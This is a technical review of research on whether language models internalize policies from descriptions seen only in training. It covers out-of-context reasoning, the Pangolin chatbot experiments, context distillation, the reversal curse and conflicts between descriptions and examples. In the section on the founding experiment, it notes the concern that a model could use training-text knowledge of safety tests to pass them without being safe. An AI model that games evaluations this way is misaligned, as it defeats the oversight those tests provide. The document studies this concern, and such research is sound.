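# Acting on descriptions seen only in training as evidence that language models internalize policies

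## What counts as internalizing a policy

A policy is a written statement of how a language model should behave. It may be a single rule for a customer-service bot or a long constitution that sets out a model's values and priorities. The usual way to get a model to follow a policy is to include the text in every prompt. Since at least 2021, researchers have also tried to train models to follow policies without the text in the prompt. When this works, people say the model has internalized the policy. The word covers several claims, which may not all be true of the same model. For example, a model may be able to state a rule without following it, or the reverse.

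A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed it an enormous body of text and adjust the weights until it predicts the next word well. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two of the methods: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains further on a chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it gets rewards for desirable outputs and penalties for undesirable ones. More generally, fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model on a smaller, selected body of text.

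When people use the finished model, its weights normally stay fixed and it works from its context window, the text it can take in at one time. The window holds the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and whatever the model has written so far. In many current models, that includes a chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. So a policy can affect an answer either because its text is in the window or because training left a trace of it in the weights.

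### Descriptions, demonstrations and out-of-context reasoning

Suppose an online shop's assistant has a rule to pay refunds of up to $200 itself and pass anything larger to a manager. A news article reporting that the assistant does this is a declarative description, because it states what the assistant does without showing it. A transcript in which a customer asks for a $340 refund and the assistant fetches a manager is a demonstration, because it shows the behaviour.

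The distinction between describing a behaviour and showing it is not always clear. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models at the AI company Anthropic on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories were written as ordinary prose without chat formatting, but a story that narrates a good decision from the AI's point of view shows a fair amount of the behaviour as well as describing it.

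A model that acts on a description absent from its prompt is using what researchers call out-of-context reasoning. It draws on training text to reach a conclusion or an action, and neither the text nor the reasoning steps appear in the prompt or the output. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) first defined the term in *Taken out of context*. Their definition requires that a training document influence the output, that its connection to the prompt be subtle enough that noticing it takes an understanding of both, and that the model not write out its reasoning. They were interested in the step from declarative knowledge (knowing that something is so) to procedural knowledge (knowing how to do it).

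Definitions of out-of-context reasoning have drifted since. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, counts any conclusion that needs non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning is absent from the context window. His example is a model that immediately names the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. He also counts mental arithmetic. Evans, an author of the 2023 paper, notes that other definitions exist. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, mean the ability to deduce implications by associating concepts, even concepts with no causal link, so the same process also produces some false conclusions. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) uses the term in a sense much closer to policies. After training on documents about a character, a model behaves like that character when it gets a cue about its identity. In *Connecting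 the Dots* (2024), the term covers the reverse direction, in which models infer a rule from examples and then state it.

Suppose the shop's assistant, with no policy in its prompt, writes in its chain of thought that $340 is over the limit and that a manager must decide. It has drawn on its training, but because it wrote out its reasoning, this isn't out-of-context reasoning under either Berglund and colleagues' definition or Evans's. It could still be a good case of internalization, so the two concepts overlap but are not the same.

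### A formal definition

The clearest statement of internalization comes from work on business rules by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*. Let *q* be the user's query, *I* the general instructions and *P* the policy. A model *M* has fully internalized *P* when

M(q, I) ~ M(q, I, P)

that is, when it produces equivalent outputs with the policy and without it. (In practice they leave a short identifier in the prompt to mark which policy applies.) For the shop, *q* is the customer's message, *I* might be "you are a support agent and these are your tools", and *P* is the rulebook.

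Internalization comes in degrees, so it helps to have a distance. A model's output is a probability distribution over possible replies, and the usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they part. Write M₀ for the model before training and M₁ for the model afterwards:

gap = average over q of KL( M₁(· | q, I) ‖ M₀(· | q, I, P) )

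A smaller gap means the model has internalized the policy more fully. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) train models to shrink a gap of this form, which they compute one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

The subscripts matter because without them a model could pass by ignoring the policy. Liu and colleagues write a single *M* on both sides, so on a literal reading, a model passes if its outputs are the same with and without *P* in the prompt. Using the original model as a fixed reference rules out most of these cases, but a policy that the original model already ignored in its prompt would still count as internalized before any training.

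The standard is what the model does with the policy in its prompt, which can fall well short of compliance. Liu and colleagues found that models often failed to follow complicated policies even with the full text in front of them, and a perfect copy of such a model would repeat those failures. A trained model can also differ from the prompted model by doing better. In one of Ye and colleagues' tests, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 59.4% with no special system prompt, 66.4% with one, and 76.3% after they had distilled the prompt into the weights and removed it. The higher score is good for the user, but it shows that the trained model has moved past the behaviour the prompt produced, presumably because it also got practice on the task. Task accuracy is therefore a rough proxy for the gap between the trained and prompted models.

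*When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a policy is put back in the prompt of a model trained to internalize it, using system prompts, hints for simple games and advice on mathematics problems. In 8 of the 14 set-ups, restoring the text lowered the model's accuracy and often overturned answers that had been right without it. Wang and colleagues argue that internalization is robust only if the trained model without the text matches the original model with the text in its prompt, and if the trained model's output stays the same when the text returns. The second requirement goes beyond the definition above. Ordinary training of this sort constrains only behaviour without the text, so it is perhaps unsurprising that behaviour with the text changes. Wang and colleagues also consider internalization incomplete if the model still improves when it gets the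 text back.

Because all of this concerns behaviour, a small gap could come from a stored rule that the model applies, a set of habits that happen to agree with the rule, or memorized replies to familiar questions. *EKLAV* (2026) trains models with a teacher's reasoning in their input, then tests them without it, and similarly cautions that good scores do not prove that the models internalized the teacher's way of reasoning.

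Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) use the word more loosely in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, the paper from which Berglund and colleagues took the phrase "out-of-context". They say that a model internalizes a statement when it treats the statement as true when answering related questions. A model that has internalized "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would send a tourist to Rome. By that standard, the shop's assistant could internalize the sentence about refunds as a fact about some shop and still pay out $340.

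### Recall, acting and reasoning

Suppose developers have trained the assistant on articles about the invented refund rule and left the rule out of its prompt. If someone asks what happens to refund requests above $200 and the assistant answers that a manager decides, it has shown recall, which a quiz can measure.

To test whether the assistant acts on the policy, a researcher can give it a customer who wants a $340 refund for a broken coffee grinder and mentions no rules. The assistant has one tool that pays refunds and another that calls a manager, and it complies by calling the manager. A fair test would also include a $90 request, which the assistant should pay, because an assistant that sends every complaint to the manager would pass the $340 test without having learned the rule.

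Reasoning from the policy is harder to identify. The clearest sign is a chain of thought in which the model notes that $340 exceeds the limit and concludes that a manager must decide. The limit must also affect the decision, since the assistant might have called the manager anyway. One check would be to train a second copy on articles that put the limit at $400 and see whether the stated reason and the decision both change. Another would be to have a customer request two $170 refunds on a single order, each under the limit. A model that reasons from the rule should at least raise the question of whether they count together, while one that has only learned to escalate large sums would approve both.

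Recall without acting is the best documented of the mismatches. Berglund and colleagues found that even their smallest models learned to recall descriptions about as well as the test allowed, but improved much less at acting on them. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) found a related gap with plain facts in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They fine-tuned six models on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. A model might learn that a certain gene is active in embryos and, separately, that a certain drug targets that gene. The models recalled single facts correctly 97% to almost 100% of the time, but answered only about 5% to 18% of questions correctly when they had to join two facts, such as which drug targets the gene active in embryos. The gap was far smaller on questions about what two items had in common, where the models had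 often already memorized the answer. Facts about genes and drugs are very different from rules of conduct, so the percentages should not be carried over to policies, but the results do show that a model can recall facts almost perfectly and still often fail to combine them.

The reverse mismatch is easy to construct. Developers could train the assistant on thousands of transcripts in which large refunds go to a manager but no rule is ever mentioned. The assistant might then handle refunds correctly but make up a limit when asked what the shop's is. Reasoning can also fail to match action, as when the assistant cites the limit in its chain of thought, decides that this customer deserves an exception, and issues the refund.

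A model's explanation of a choice it has already made is weaker evidence of internalization than it may seem. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an open-weight OpenAI model to follow constitutions that shared five rules, including preferences for certain cheeses and for American companies, but gave different justifications for them. When asked to explain a choice, a model whose constitution based the rules on its own authority cited the constitution, and one whose constitution based them on American interests cited those interests. The models had clearly learned the justifications for their rules, but their answers don't establish whether those justifications influenced the choices, since explaining a past choice is closer to recall.

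The three abilities need not diverge. Kutasov and colleagues warned that a model might memorize a constitution without internalizing it, and they separately tested factual recall, open-ended questions about values, and conduct in fictional dilemmas. The scores rose together across their experimental models, which they took as a sign that the models were "somewhat internalizing the content". This is encouraging, but the models also differed in how much constitutional text they had trained on, and more text could raise each score through a separate mechanism.

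### Why leave the demonstrations out

A trained model might follow a policy because of an instruction in the prompt, imitation of examples, habits from earlier training, or a description of the policy in its training data. Of the designs in common use, description-only training best isolates the effect of the description. Experimenters train the model on text about the behaviour, exclude all demonstrations of it from the data, and test with a prompt that does not contain the policy. This rules out prompt instructions and imitation, so any compliance beyond what the model showed before this training must come from the text. Berglund and colleagues used this design with made-up chatbots such as Pangolin, which answers in German.

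The condition "beyond what the model showed before" matters because most assistants are already fairly honest, so honest answers after training on an honesty policy prove little. Khursheed and colleagues included a cheese preference in their constitutions because the original model did not have that preference, whereas it already partly followed the rules about honesty and harm. A control model that gets the same training without the relevant descriptions serves the same purpose.

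The training data must also be checked for examples of the task being tested. Berglund and colleagues had a chatbot rewrite each description in hundreds of ways, then checked by hand that no rewrite contained such an example. They allowed demonstrations of other tasks by other chatbots, which can teach a model that descriptions predict behaviour without showing it the behaviour being tested. They also acknowledged that their tasks were familiar. The larger models had been trained on plenty of German in pretraining, for example, so the description only had to elicit an existing skill. Success in such an experiment shows that text can select a behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence that text can teach a new one.

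Context distillation, the main alternative, trains a model on answers that the policy has already shaped. *RoDeL* (2026) describes the standard version. A teacher model answers a batch of questions with the document in its prompt, and a student, usually the same model without the document, is trained to reproduce those answers. An early case, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), started with a 4,600-word prompt meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. It ran a 52-billion-parameter model with the prompt, stored the probabilities of the 50 most likely next tokens at each position, and trained models of several sizes to match those probabilities without the prompt.

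Newer versions let the student write the answers. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), the student replies without the constitution, and a frozen copy of the same model, with the constitution in its system prompt, computes the probability it would have given each token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's. Ye and colleagues favour this approach because the student is corrected on the kind of text it will produce. The student has no finished answer to copy, but every correction still comes from a model with the policy in its prompt.

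The crucial difference between context distillation and training on descriptions is that a context-distilled student need never see the policy's text, only its effects on the teacher's answers. The student may learn to refer large refunds to a manager without knowing the rule. The method also trains directly to reduce the gap in the formal definition, so a small gap afterwards, on questions like those in training, mainly shows that the training worked. It cannot show that training on a description of a behaviour is enough to produce it.

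Developers who want a well-behaved model have little reason to keep the methods apart. Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching principles and demonstrating the conduct worked best together. Khursheed and colleagues trained models first on documents describing the rules, then on context-distilled answers, and then with reinforcement learning in which another model judged how well each answer fitted the constitution. By the end, their models almost always chose the favoured cheese. Because that final score reflects all three stages, the relevant evidence about descriptions is the measurement taken after the document stage, before the model has trained on any compliant answers.

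## From a description to the described behaviour

Berglund and colleagues ran the founding experiment in 2023 because they were worried about safety testing. Pretraining text includes papers, code and posts that explain how developers test language models. A model that could use this material during a test, even when the prompt didn't mention it, might pass without being safe. To study this ability on a small scale, they invented seven chatbots, each with one simple habit, such as Pangolin, which answered in German, and trained models on sentences describing those habits.

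### One question from training text to score

The researchers wrote five sentences by hand about Pangolin, a chatbot that answers in German. They showed samples of these to ChatGPT and asked for much more varied versions, thirty at a time. They discarded any that lacked required words such as "German" and stopped when they had 300. Some versions read like advertising ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin"), but none contained a reply in German. The researchers produced 300 sentences in the same way for each of the other six chatbots and for each of three auxiliary chatbots that were not used in the tests. Each auxiliary chatbot also had 50 demonstrations, which brought the full set to 3,150 short documents.

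Berglund and colleagues then trained a GPT-3 base model from OpenAI on one pass through the set. Its only training on Pangolin was to predict the next word in sentences about the chatbot. The test prompt presented "What's the weather like?" as an input to Pangolin and ended with Pangolin's name and a colon, which the model had to continue. The prompt did not contain the word "German". A language-detection program checked whether the reply was in German, so "Es ist sonnig" scored 1 and "It's sunny" scored 0. The researchers tested the model on 100 questions for each of the seven chatbots and averaged the seven accuracies.

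To score, the model has to connect the name to the rule and then write a German sentence, without writing the rule down. The researchers read ten replies per task to check whether the model was reciting the description first, and found no cases. However, some of their scoring was lenient. For the chatbot that gives countries' calling codes, any reply containing the right number counted, so "Its international code is +263" would pass even though its opening words name the task.

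Pangolin was one of the failures. In the main test, the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (weights), scored 0% on Pangolin's task, answering in German. It earned its average score on the tasks for other chatbots.

### Where the successes came from

In their first attempt, Berglund and colleagues repeated one sentence for each chatbot 300 times and trained for up to five passes through the data. The largest GPT-3 scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before this training, and they attributed the difference to noise in the scoring of one task. Replacing the copies with 300 paraphrases raised accuracy to 17%, with no demonstrations in the data. Paraphrasing even a tenth of the sentences was enough to raise accuracy above its level before this training.

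The auxiliary demonstrations raised the figure. In one, a user asks a chatbot how it is, and the chatbot notes to itself that it must respond in French, then replies "Bien". With demonstrations for all three auxiliary chatbots, the largest GPT-3 averaged 37%. Training on demonstrations without paraphrases did no better than no training.

These averages hide large differences between the chatbots. The table gives accuracy with both paraphrases and auxiliary demonstrations.

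| Chatbot | Described behaviour | Largest GPT-3 | Smallest GPT-3 | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Replies to everything that it is helpful, harmless and honest | 100% | 60% | 76% |
| Raccoon | Gives the antonym of an adjective | 70% | 0% | 51% |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Narwhal | Labels text as positive or negative | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Kakapo | Picks out the name in a message | 10% | 0% | 2% |
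| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Quokka's row is weaker evidence than it looks. Its description contains the exact sentence the model has to output, so a model can succeed by repeating its training text, which is closer to recall than to acting on a description. A model that always succeeded on Quokka and never on the others would average 14%. The smallest GPT-3 averaged 10%, nearly all of it from Quokka, and even the 17% without demonstrations could be mostly recall.

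Narwhal has only two possible labels, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 10% suggests that the model usually did not attempt the task. Raccoon and Aardvark are the best evidence because the right antonym or calling code depends on the input, and the largest GPT-3 usually gave the right one with no example of either task in this training.

Accuracy rose with size across the four GPT-3 models, from 10% to 14%, 29% and 37%. Part of this increase is unrelated to memory, because smaller models also do worse at these tasks when the instruction is in the prompt. Every model did better when the description was in its prompt than when it was only in its training data, and the gap was wider for the largest GPT-3 model than for the second largest. So even the best model fell well short of the formal standard for internalization.

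Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the test prompt. Disguising the question as a line of Python code cut the largest model's average from 37% to 19%. Adding a worked example from an auxiliary chatbot, as a hint that the model should act on descriptions, cut the score on another prompt from 34% to 8%. However, accuracy dropped only modestly when Berglund and colleagues diluted the descriptions with ordinary web text until it made up 80% of the training data. Accuracy also improved with model size on a separate set of language tasks, which they chose by an automatic procedure.

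Even the smallest GPT-3 recalled the descriptions easily. The researchers tested recall by asking what each chatbot does, using 50 prompts that were absent from training, and marked the answers by keyword. Larger models needed fewer training sentences to reach the best possible score. It makes sense that recalling a description was easier than acting on it, because a model can recall Pangolin's habit by producing the word "German", which ChatGPT had to include in every paraphrase, but acting on it requires German words that no Pangolin sentence contained. A developer who checked only that a model could state its policy would have passed the smallest GPT-3, even though it could perform almost none of the described behaviours.

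### Two facts from separate documents

All of these prompts contained the chatbot's name, so the model needed only one fact from training (the one-hop case). In the two-hop version, some documents stated that a company called Latent makes Pangolin, others stated that Pangolin answers in German, and no document contained both facts. The prompt then referred to Pangolin only indirectly, for example as Latent's AI assistant or as an assistant with a 64k context window. To answer in German, the model had to identify the assistant as Pangolin and then recall how Pangolin behaves.

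LLaMA-13B had the best average, at 9%. But with one prompt wording, GPT-3 models answered most of the Pangolin questions in German. Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain this. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if German was rare under the other chatbots' aliases, since a model that had begun answering in German generally would get the same score. Oddly, the largest GPT-3 also managed German with two hops but failed with one. The two results came from different prompt wordings, which suggests that the format of the question can matter as much as the number of facts.

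The 9% does not establish a limit for current models. Evans (2026) notes in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* that the 2023 papers studied weaker models, and describes more recent posts by Ryan Greenblatt as a notable update on multi-hop reasoning. Still, the drug and gene questions of Dai and colleagues show that newer models can have similar trouble when both facts come from fine-tuning.

### Why the wording of a description matters

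Berglund and colleagues left open why paraphrases help. A useful way into the question comes from Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, who separate two losses (a loss is a number that training tries to make small). Let *c* be a cue such as the chatbot's name, *s* the description, *x* the user's input and *y* the correct reply:

description loss = −log p(s | c)

behaviour loss = −log p(y | c, x)

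Training on descriptions optimizes only the description loss, so the model gets better at predicting "answers in German" after the name Pangolin. It does not optimize the behaviour loss, which is measured on replies like "Es ist sonnig". If the behaviour loss also falls, that is a side effect of how the network has stored the description.

If the model sees one sentence 300 times, it can lower its loss on the descriptions by memorizing the string, which it may reproduce only when a prompt starts the same way. Three hundred paraphrases have little in common except the link between Pangolin and German, so the model is more likely to store that link in a form that other prompts can trigger. This explanation is plausible, but the chatbot experiments don't test it directly.

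Paraphrases can also change the order in which things appear, which matters because models can fail to recall a fact in the reverse of the order they saw in training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. For some celebrities, the description always came before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Asked for the name that matched a description, the largest model was right 96.7% of the time. When the question gave the name and asked for the description, accuracy was 0.1%. For celebrities whose names came first in training, the model, when given the description, assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Each fact came with 30 paraphrases, all in the original order, so paraphrasing alone did not help.

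The same models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so the problem lies in what they learn from training. Berglund and colleagues suggest that when a model learns to predict B after A, the update adds information about B to its representation of A, without necessarily adding information about A to its representation of B.

Their experiment on instructions is the most relevant to written policies. They trained Llama-1 models on arbitrary pairs of questions and answers, such as a question about a favourite childhood book and the answer *Charlotte's Web*. One dataset put the question first ("Answer this question with this answer") and the other put the answer first ("Answer with this when you see this question"). Both also included worked examples for 1,000 of the 1,100 pairs. On the remaining pairs, models trained on question-first instructions scored above 80%, while models trained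 on answer-first instructions scored below 7%, probably by chance.

The shop's refund rule can be written in two orders. "When a refund exceeds $200, call a manager" puts the condition first, as a real conversation does. "Call a manager when a refund exceeds $200" puts the action first. The two sentences mean the same thing to a person, but the Llama results suggest that a model trained on the second might not act on it. The results may not carry over to this rule, though, since calling a manager is a far more natural response to a large refund than *Charlotte's Web* is to a question about books.

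 The comparison is loose for that reason, and a familiar action might survive the unfavourable order better than an arbitrary answer does.

The repeated chatbot sentences failed even though a sentence like "The Pangolin AI replies in German" already puts the name before the habit, as the test prompt does. Order therefore cannot fully explain the failure, and varied phrasing seems to have an effect of its own.

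The reversal failure persists in newer models. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that Gemma-3 4B, a Google model from 2025, still scored near 0% on reversed facts after ordinary next-word training, even though the data showed many other facts in both orders. However, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, greatly improved performance on reversal tasks by training models on text in both its normal order and a reversed order that kept names intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports a cure that changes only the training data.

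Coda-Forno and colleagues tried training the model to write out a fact in full after seeing it with a piece blanked out. This raised Gemma's accuracy on the reversed celebrity facts to 45%, but accuracy returned to 0% when they never blanked out the name that the reversed question asks for. The model learned the reverse direction only when training made it predict that direction, and its internal states looked as though it had stored two separate entries. This suggests that training documents about a policy should state each rule in both orders.

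### Using a description to find a reward

A description that barely changes behaviour can still have a large effect on later training. Berglund and colleagues showed this with LLaMA-7B and reinforcement learning. They first trained one copy of the model on the chatbot descriptions and a control copy on the same data without the sentences about Pangolin. Neither copy saw a demonstration of German. Both then practised writing one-sentence film reviews as Pangolin, in response to English prompts, for this reward:

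R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · is_german(y)

The sentiment term runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for more positive reviews. The other term adds 10 points if the review is in German, and the prompt contains no hint of this term.

The control learned to write glowing reviews, but its reward levelled off at about 0.95 and it never found the German bonus. After 500 training steps, the copy trained on the Pangolin descriptions answered in German 88% of the time and had an average reward of 9.16. The bonus accounts for about 8.8 of that, which leaves less than 0.4 for sentiment. These figures are averages over 50 runs per condition. Since the two copies differed only in the Pangolin sentences, the descriptions must have caused the difference.

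Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model produces during training. If the control wrote a German review once in a million attempts, it would probably never receive the bonus, so training would have nothing to reinforce. If the description raises the rate to one in a hundred, a thousand attempts will include about ten German reviews, each receiving about ten times the normal reward, and training will quickly make them more common. (These rates are illustrative, but LLaMA-7B did answer 9% of Pangolin's questions in German in the one-hop test, with a different prompt.) The 88% therefore reflects both the description, which supplied the first few German reviews, and the reward, which reinforced them.

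In Berglund and colleagues' detailed measurements, German became more common after this training for Barracuda, described as a French speaker, and for Narwhal, described in this experiment as a Spanish speaker, but the increase was at least ten times smaller than for Pangolin. This is a much weaker spread than they suggest when they report that the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named other chatbots, and conclude that it was by then ignoring the descriptions. Barracuda's French stayed at around 6% of replies. Narwhal's Spanish rose from 0.01% to 0.15%, which might be a faint sign that the model had also learned to follow descriptions in general.

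So the model mostly learned a narrow habit of writing German as Pangolin, with some German outside that role. These results cannot show whether the description still influenced the habit, because the description and the reward both favoured German. The description clearly did not confine the habit to Pangolin.

### Pangolin on a newer model

No one seems to have fully rerun the seven-chatbot test on a leading model of 2025 or 2026. In the closest study, *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) reused Pangolin and Albatross and added Axolotl, a chatbot that uses words beginning with vowels. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each chatbot. As in the original test, they checked by hand that none of the training text showed the behaviour.

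Their main question was the reverse, whether a model could infer its name from its behaviour. They gave a model a conversation in which its own earlier replies were in German, then asked for its name. GPT-4o said Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% without any conversation, so the German replies made an already common answer much more common. It could not identify Albatross or Axolotl from their replies, and GPT-4o mini failed with all three. One success in six is a weak result for models so much stronger than GPT-3, although inferring a chatbot's name from its behaviour is a different task from behaving like a named chatbot.

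Imran and colleagues also tested whether a description speeds up later learning, much as it had in the film-review experiment. They trained GPT-4o on seven successive batches of replies, each with a higher share of words beginning with vowels. The copy trained on descriptions of Axolotl reached 50% vowel-initial words after four batches, while a copy trained on no chatbot descriptions needed all seven. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference.

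The comparison is less clean than Berglund and colleagues' because the control was trained on no chatbot descriptions, and the description training also made replies shorter. But the results share one feature with the film reviews. GPT-4o became more likely to call itself Axolotl over the first two batches, then less likely, and by the sixth batch it did so less often than at the start. By then, its vowel habit was much stronger than the control's. The model may have been forgetting the description while keeping the behaviour that the description had helped it learn.

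### Selecting a skill or teaching one

GPT-3 had already learned German, antonyms and calling codes in pretraining, so even the successes with Raccoon and Aardvark show only that text can select an existing skill. Berglund and colleagues suggested a harder test, using tasks with no examples in the pretraining data.

Cook and colleagues ran something close to that test. They generated short Python functions with made-up names, each a random combination of arithmetic and simple control flow. One, Blaankle, doubles a number and takes the absolute value of the result. A model can't know this without having seen the definition, and every model they tried scored zero before training. They then trained models on the code of 100 functions, with no worked examples, and asked the models for the output on particular inputs.

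Training on the code alone achieved little, but training in two stages worked. The model first studied 100 other functions, each with its code and 30 worked examples, and then saw only the code of the functions under test. Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, then computed the right output 37% of the time. For this model, one piece of code was about as useful as 100 worked examples, not counting the first stage of training. The two-stage training also helped models write sentences that followed invented grammars, which they did without writing out any reasoning.

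The results with code are surprisingly similar to the chatbot results. Models again needed varied prompts around each piece of code, and examples from other tasks again taught them to turn descriptions into behaviour. Training on all the material in one stage could also work, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model then needed many more repetitions of each function to get close to the two-stage result.

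The functions are new combinations of familiar operations. A model that can already double numbers and take absolute values still has to learn from the text which operations Blaankle combines, and in what order. This is more than selecting an existing skill, but less than learning an unfamiliar one from nothing. Models were more accurate when they wrote out intermediate steps, but they could then, in principle, have recalled the code and worked through it in their output. The direct answers are therefore better evidence of out-of-context reasoning.

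Many business policies resemble these functions. An assistant that already knows how to compare two sums and call a manager only needs to learn how the shop's rule combines them. But the functions were written in code, which gave them an advantage over a typical policy. When Cook and colleagues replaced the code with equivalent English descriptions, models learned less from them, though the difference shrank in larger models. In every form, models followed a procedure less reliably when they had learned it from training text than when it was in the prompt.

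## When descriptions conflict with examples or with each other

Nothing in Berglund and colleagues' training data showed Pangolin answering in English. Real training data are rarely so consistent. The shop might train its assistant on articles about the $200 limit and also on last year's transcripts, in which staff paid out $340 without asking anyone. It might also leave in an old rulebook with a $100 limit. The assistant's behavior then depends on how much influence a description has relative to examples and to other descriptions.

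### Medical advice from a model that refuses it

Meinke and Evans (2023) ran the first experiments on this kind of conflict in *Tell, don't show*. Their motivating example was a model asked for weather reports for London in 2050. It could reproduce the temperatures in reports from 2023, or raise them because its training text also included papers on climate change. Meinke and Evans also worried that a model whose training examples all show good conduct might still behave differently in a situation that other training text singles out.

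Meinke and Evans fine-tuned Llama-2-7B Chat, a small assistant model from Meta, on conversations about body parts and everyday objects. When a user asked about a problem with an object, such as a kettle, the assistant's reply began with "Sure" and gave a short answer. When the problem was with a body part, such as a knee, the reply began with "Sorry" and refused. Meinke and Evans kept a few body parts out of these conversations and added statements, in many phrasings, that chatbots should answer questions about them. When later asked about those body parts, the model could either follow the pattern in the examples and refuse or follow the statements and answer, although no single example contradicted a statement.

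To measure the influence of the statements, they compared this model with one trained on the conversations alone. Write p₁ for the probabilities from the model trained on both, p₀ for those from the model trained only on demonstrations, x for the question, and y₊ and y₋ for the two possible outputs (here an answer and a refusal). Let s be +1 if the descriptions favour y₊ and −1 if they favour y₋. The direction-adjusted effect is

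s · ( log [p₁(y₊ | x) / p₁(y₋ | x)] − log [p₀(y₊ | x) / p₀(y₋ | x)] )

The effect is how far the descriptions moved the log-odds, with a positive sign if the odds moved in the direction described. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, and an effect of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The factor s makes it possible to average over runs that steer in opposite directions, which cancels out a general drift towards one output.

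The average effect was 0.58 nats, plus or minus 0.36, which multiplies the odds of an answer by about 1.8. If the model trained only on demonstrations would answer 1% of the time, the descriptions raise that to about 1.8%.

Meinke and Evans describe the change as a rise from 1% to 3%, but the formula gives a rise to only 1.8%. Reaching 3% would take an effect of about 1.1 nats, and even the top of their range (0.94 nats) gives only 2.5%. Doubling 0.58 does give 3.1%, so perhaps the 3% includes a mistaken factor of two, but this is a guess. The paper has a single public version, from 12 December 2023, so there is no later revision to check.

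The effect is small under any conversion, but it may not be negligible. Over a million such questions, it would mean about 8,000 extra answers from a model whose relevant examples were all refusals.

### Teachers and weather

In a second task, Meinke and Evans tested many models on one conflict. They trained on 300 short profiles of schoolteachers, in which 80% of the teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women (or the reverse, in half the runs). Six countries never appeared in the profiles, but the training data included statements about each of them, such as "In Italy, the overwhelming majority of educators are female", with the majority gender varying by country. Models trained only on the profiles applied the regional pattern to unseen European and African countries.

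The table gives the direction-adjusted effect in nats. "Matching descriptions" are additional statements about countries in the profiles, and they agree with the profiles.

| Condition | GPT-3, smallest | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 6.7B | GPT-3 175B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting descriptions | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| Matching descriptions added | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 1.12 |
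| Test asks about capital cities | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Descriptions name only cities | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Descriptions avoid "male" and "female" | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.37 |

Model size made surprisingly little difference. The largest GPT-3 has about 500 times as many parameters as the smallest (330 million), but its effect was less than twice as large, and with matching descriptions the two were nearly equal. Model family mattered more. Llama-2 7B showed almost three times the effect of the largest GPT-3, and a larger effect than Llama-2 13B.

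These effects look larger as probabilities. Starting from 20%, an effect of 0.52 nats gives about 30% in GPT-3, and 1.46 nats gives about 52% in Llama-2 7B. Complete reliance on the descriptions would have given roughly 90%, an effect of 3.6 nats. So the examples had more influence than the descriptions in GPT-3, but the two had nearly equal influence in Llama-2 7B.

The weather task produced weaker results. The largest GPT-3 trained on reports in which rain became steadily more common from January to October, plus statements that November was almost always sunny and December almost always rainy, or the reverse. The descriptions had an effect of 0.34 ± 0.17 nats, enough to move a 20% chance of rain to 26%. The effect was about the same when the examples alternated between rainy and sunny months, but there was no measurable effect when they alternated between rainy and sunny years (−0.01 ±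 0.22 over four runs). The model had extended the alternation to unseen years but not to unseen months. Descriptions may matter less where the model has already learned a firm pattern from the examples, but this is based on only four runs, and the teacher profiles suggest the opposite.

Word matching alone could explain these results. If "Italy" and "female" often occur together in training, "female" becomes more likely after "Italy" even if the model hasn't understood the statement. To guard against this, Meinke and Evans wrote about half the statements as denials of the opposite, such as "almost no teachers in Italy are men", so the two sexes came up about equally often. Word counts alone would then have shifted the model's predictions little in either direction.

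They then removed the shared words, as the last three rows of the table show. Asking about Rome after training on statements about Italy still gave a positive effect, and so did the reverse. Replacing "male" and "female" with "men" and "women" weakened the effect but mostly did not remove it, except in the smallest model. In a further test on Llama-2 7B, the profiles opened with the teacher's name, so the model had to choose a man's or a woman's name before reaching the word for the teacher's sex. The effect was still 0.87 nats.

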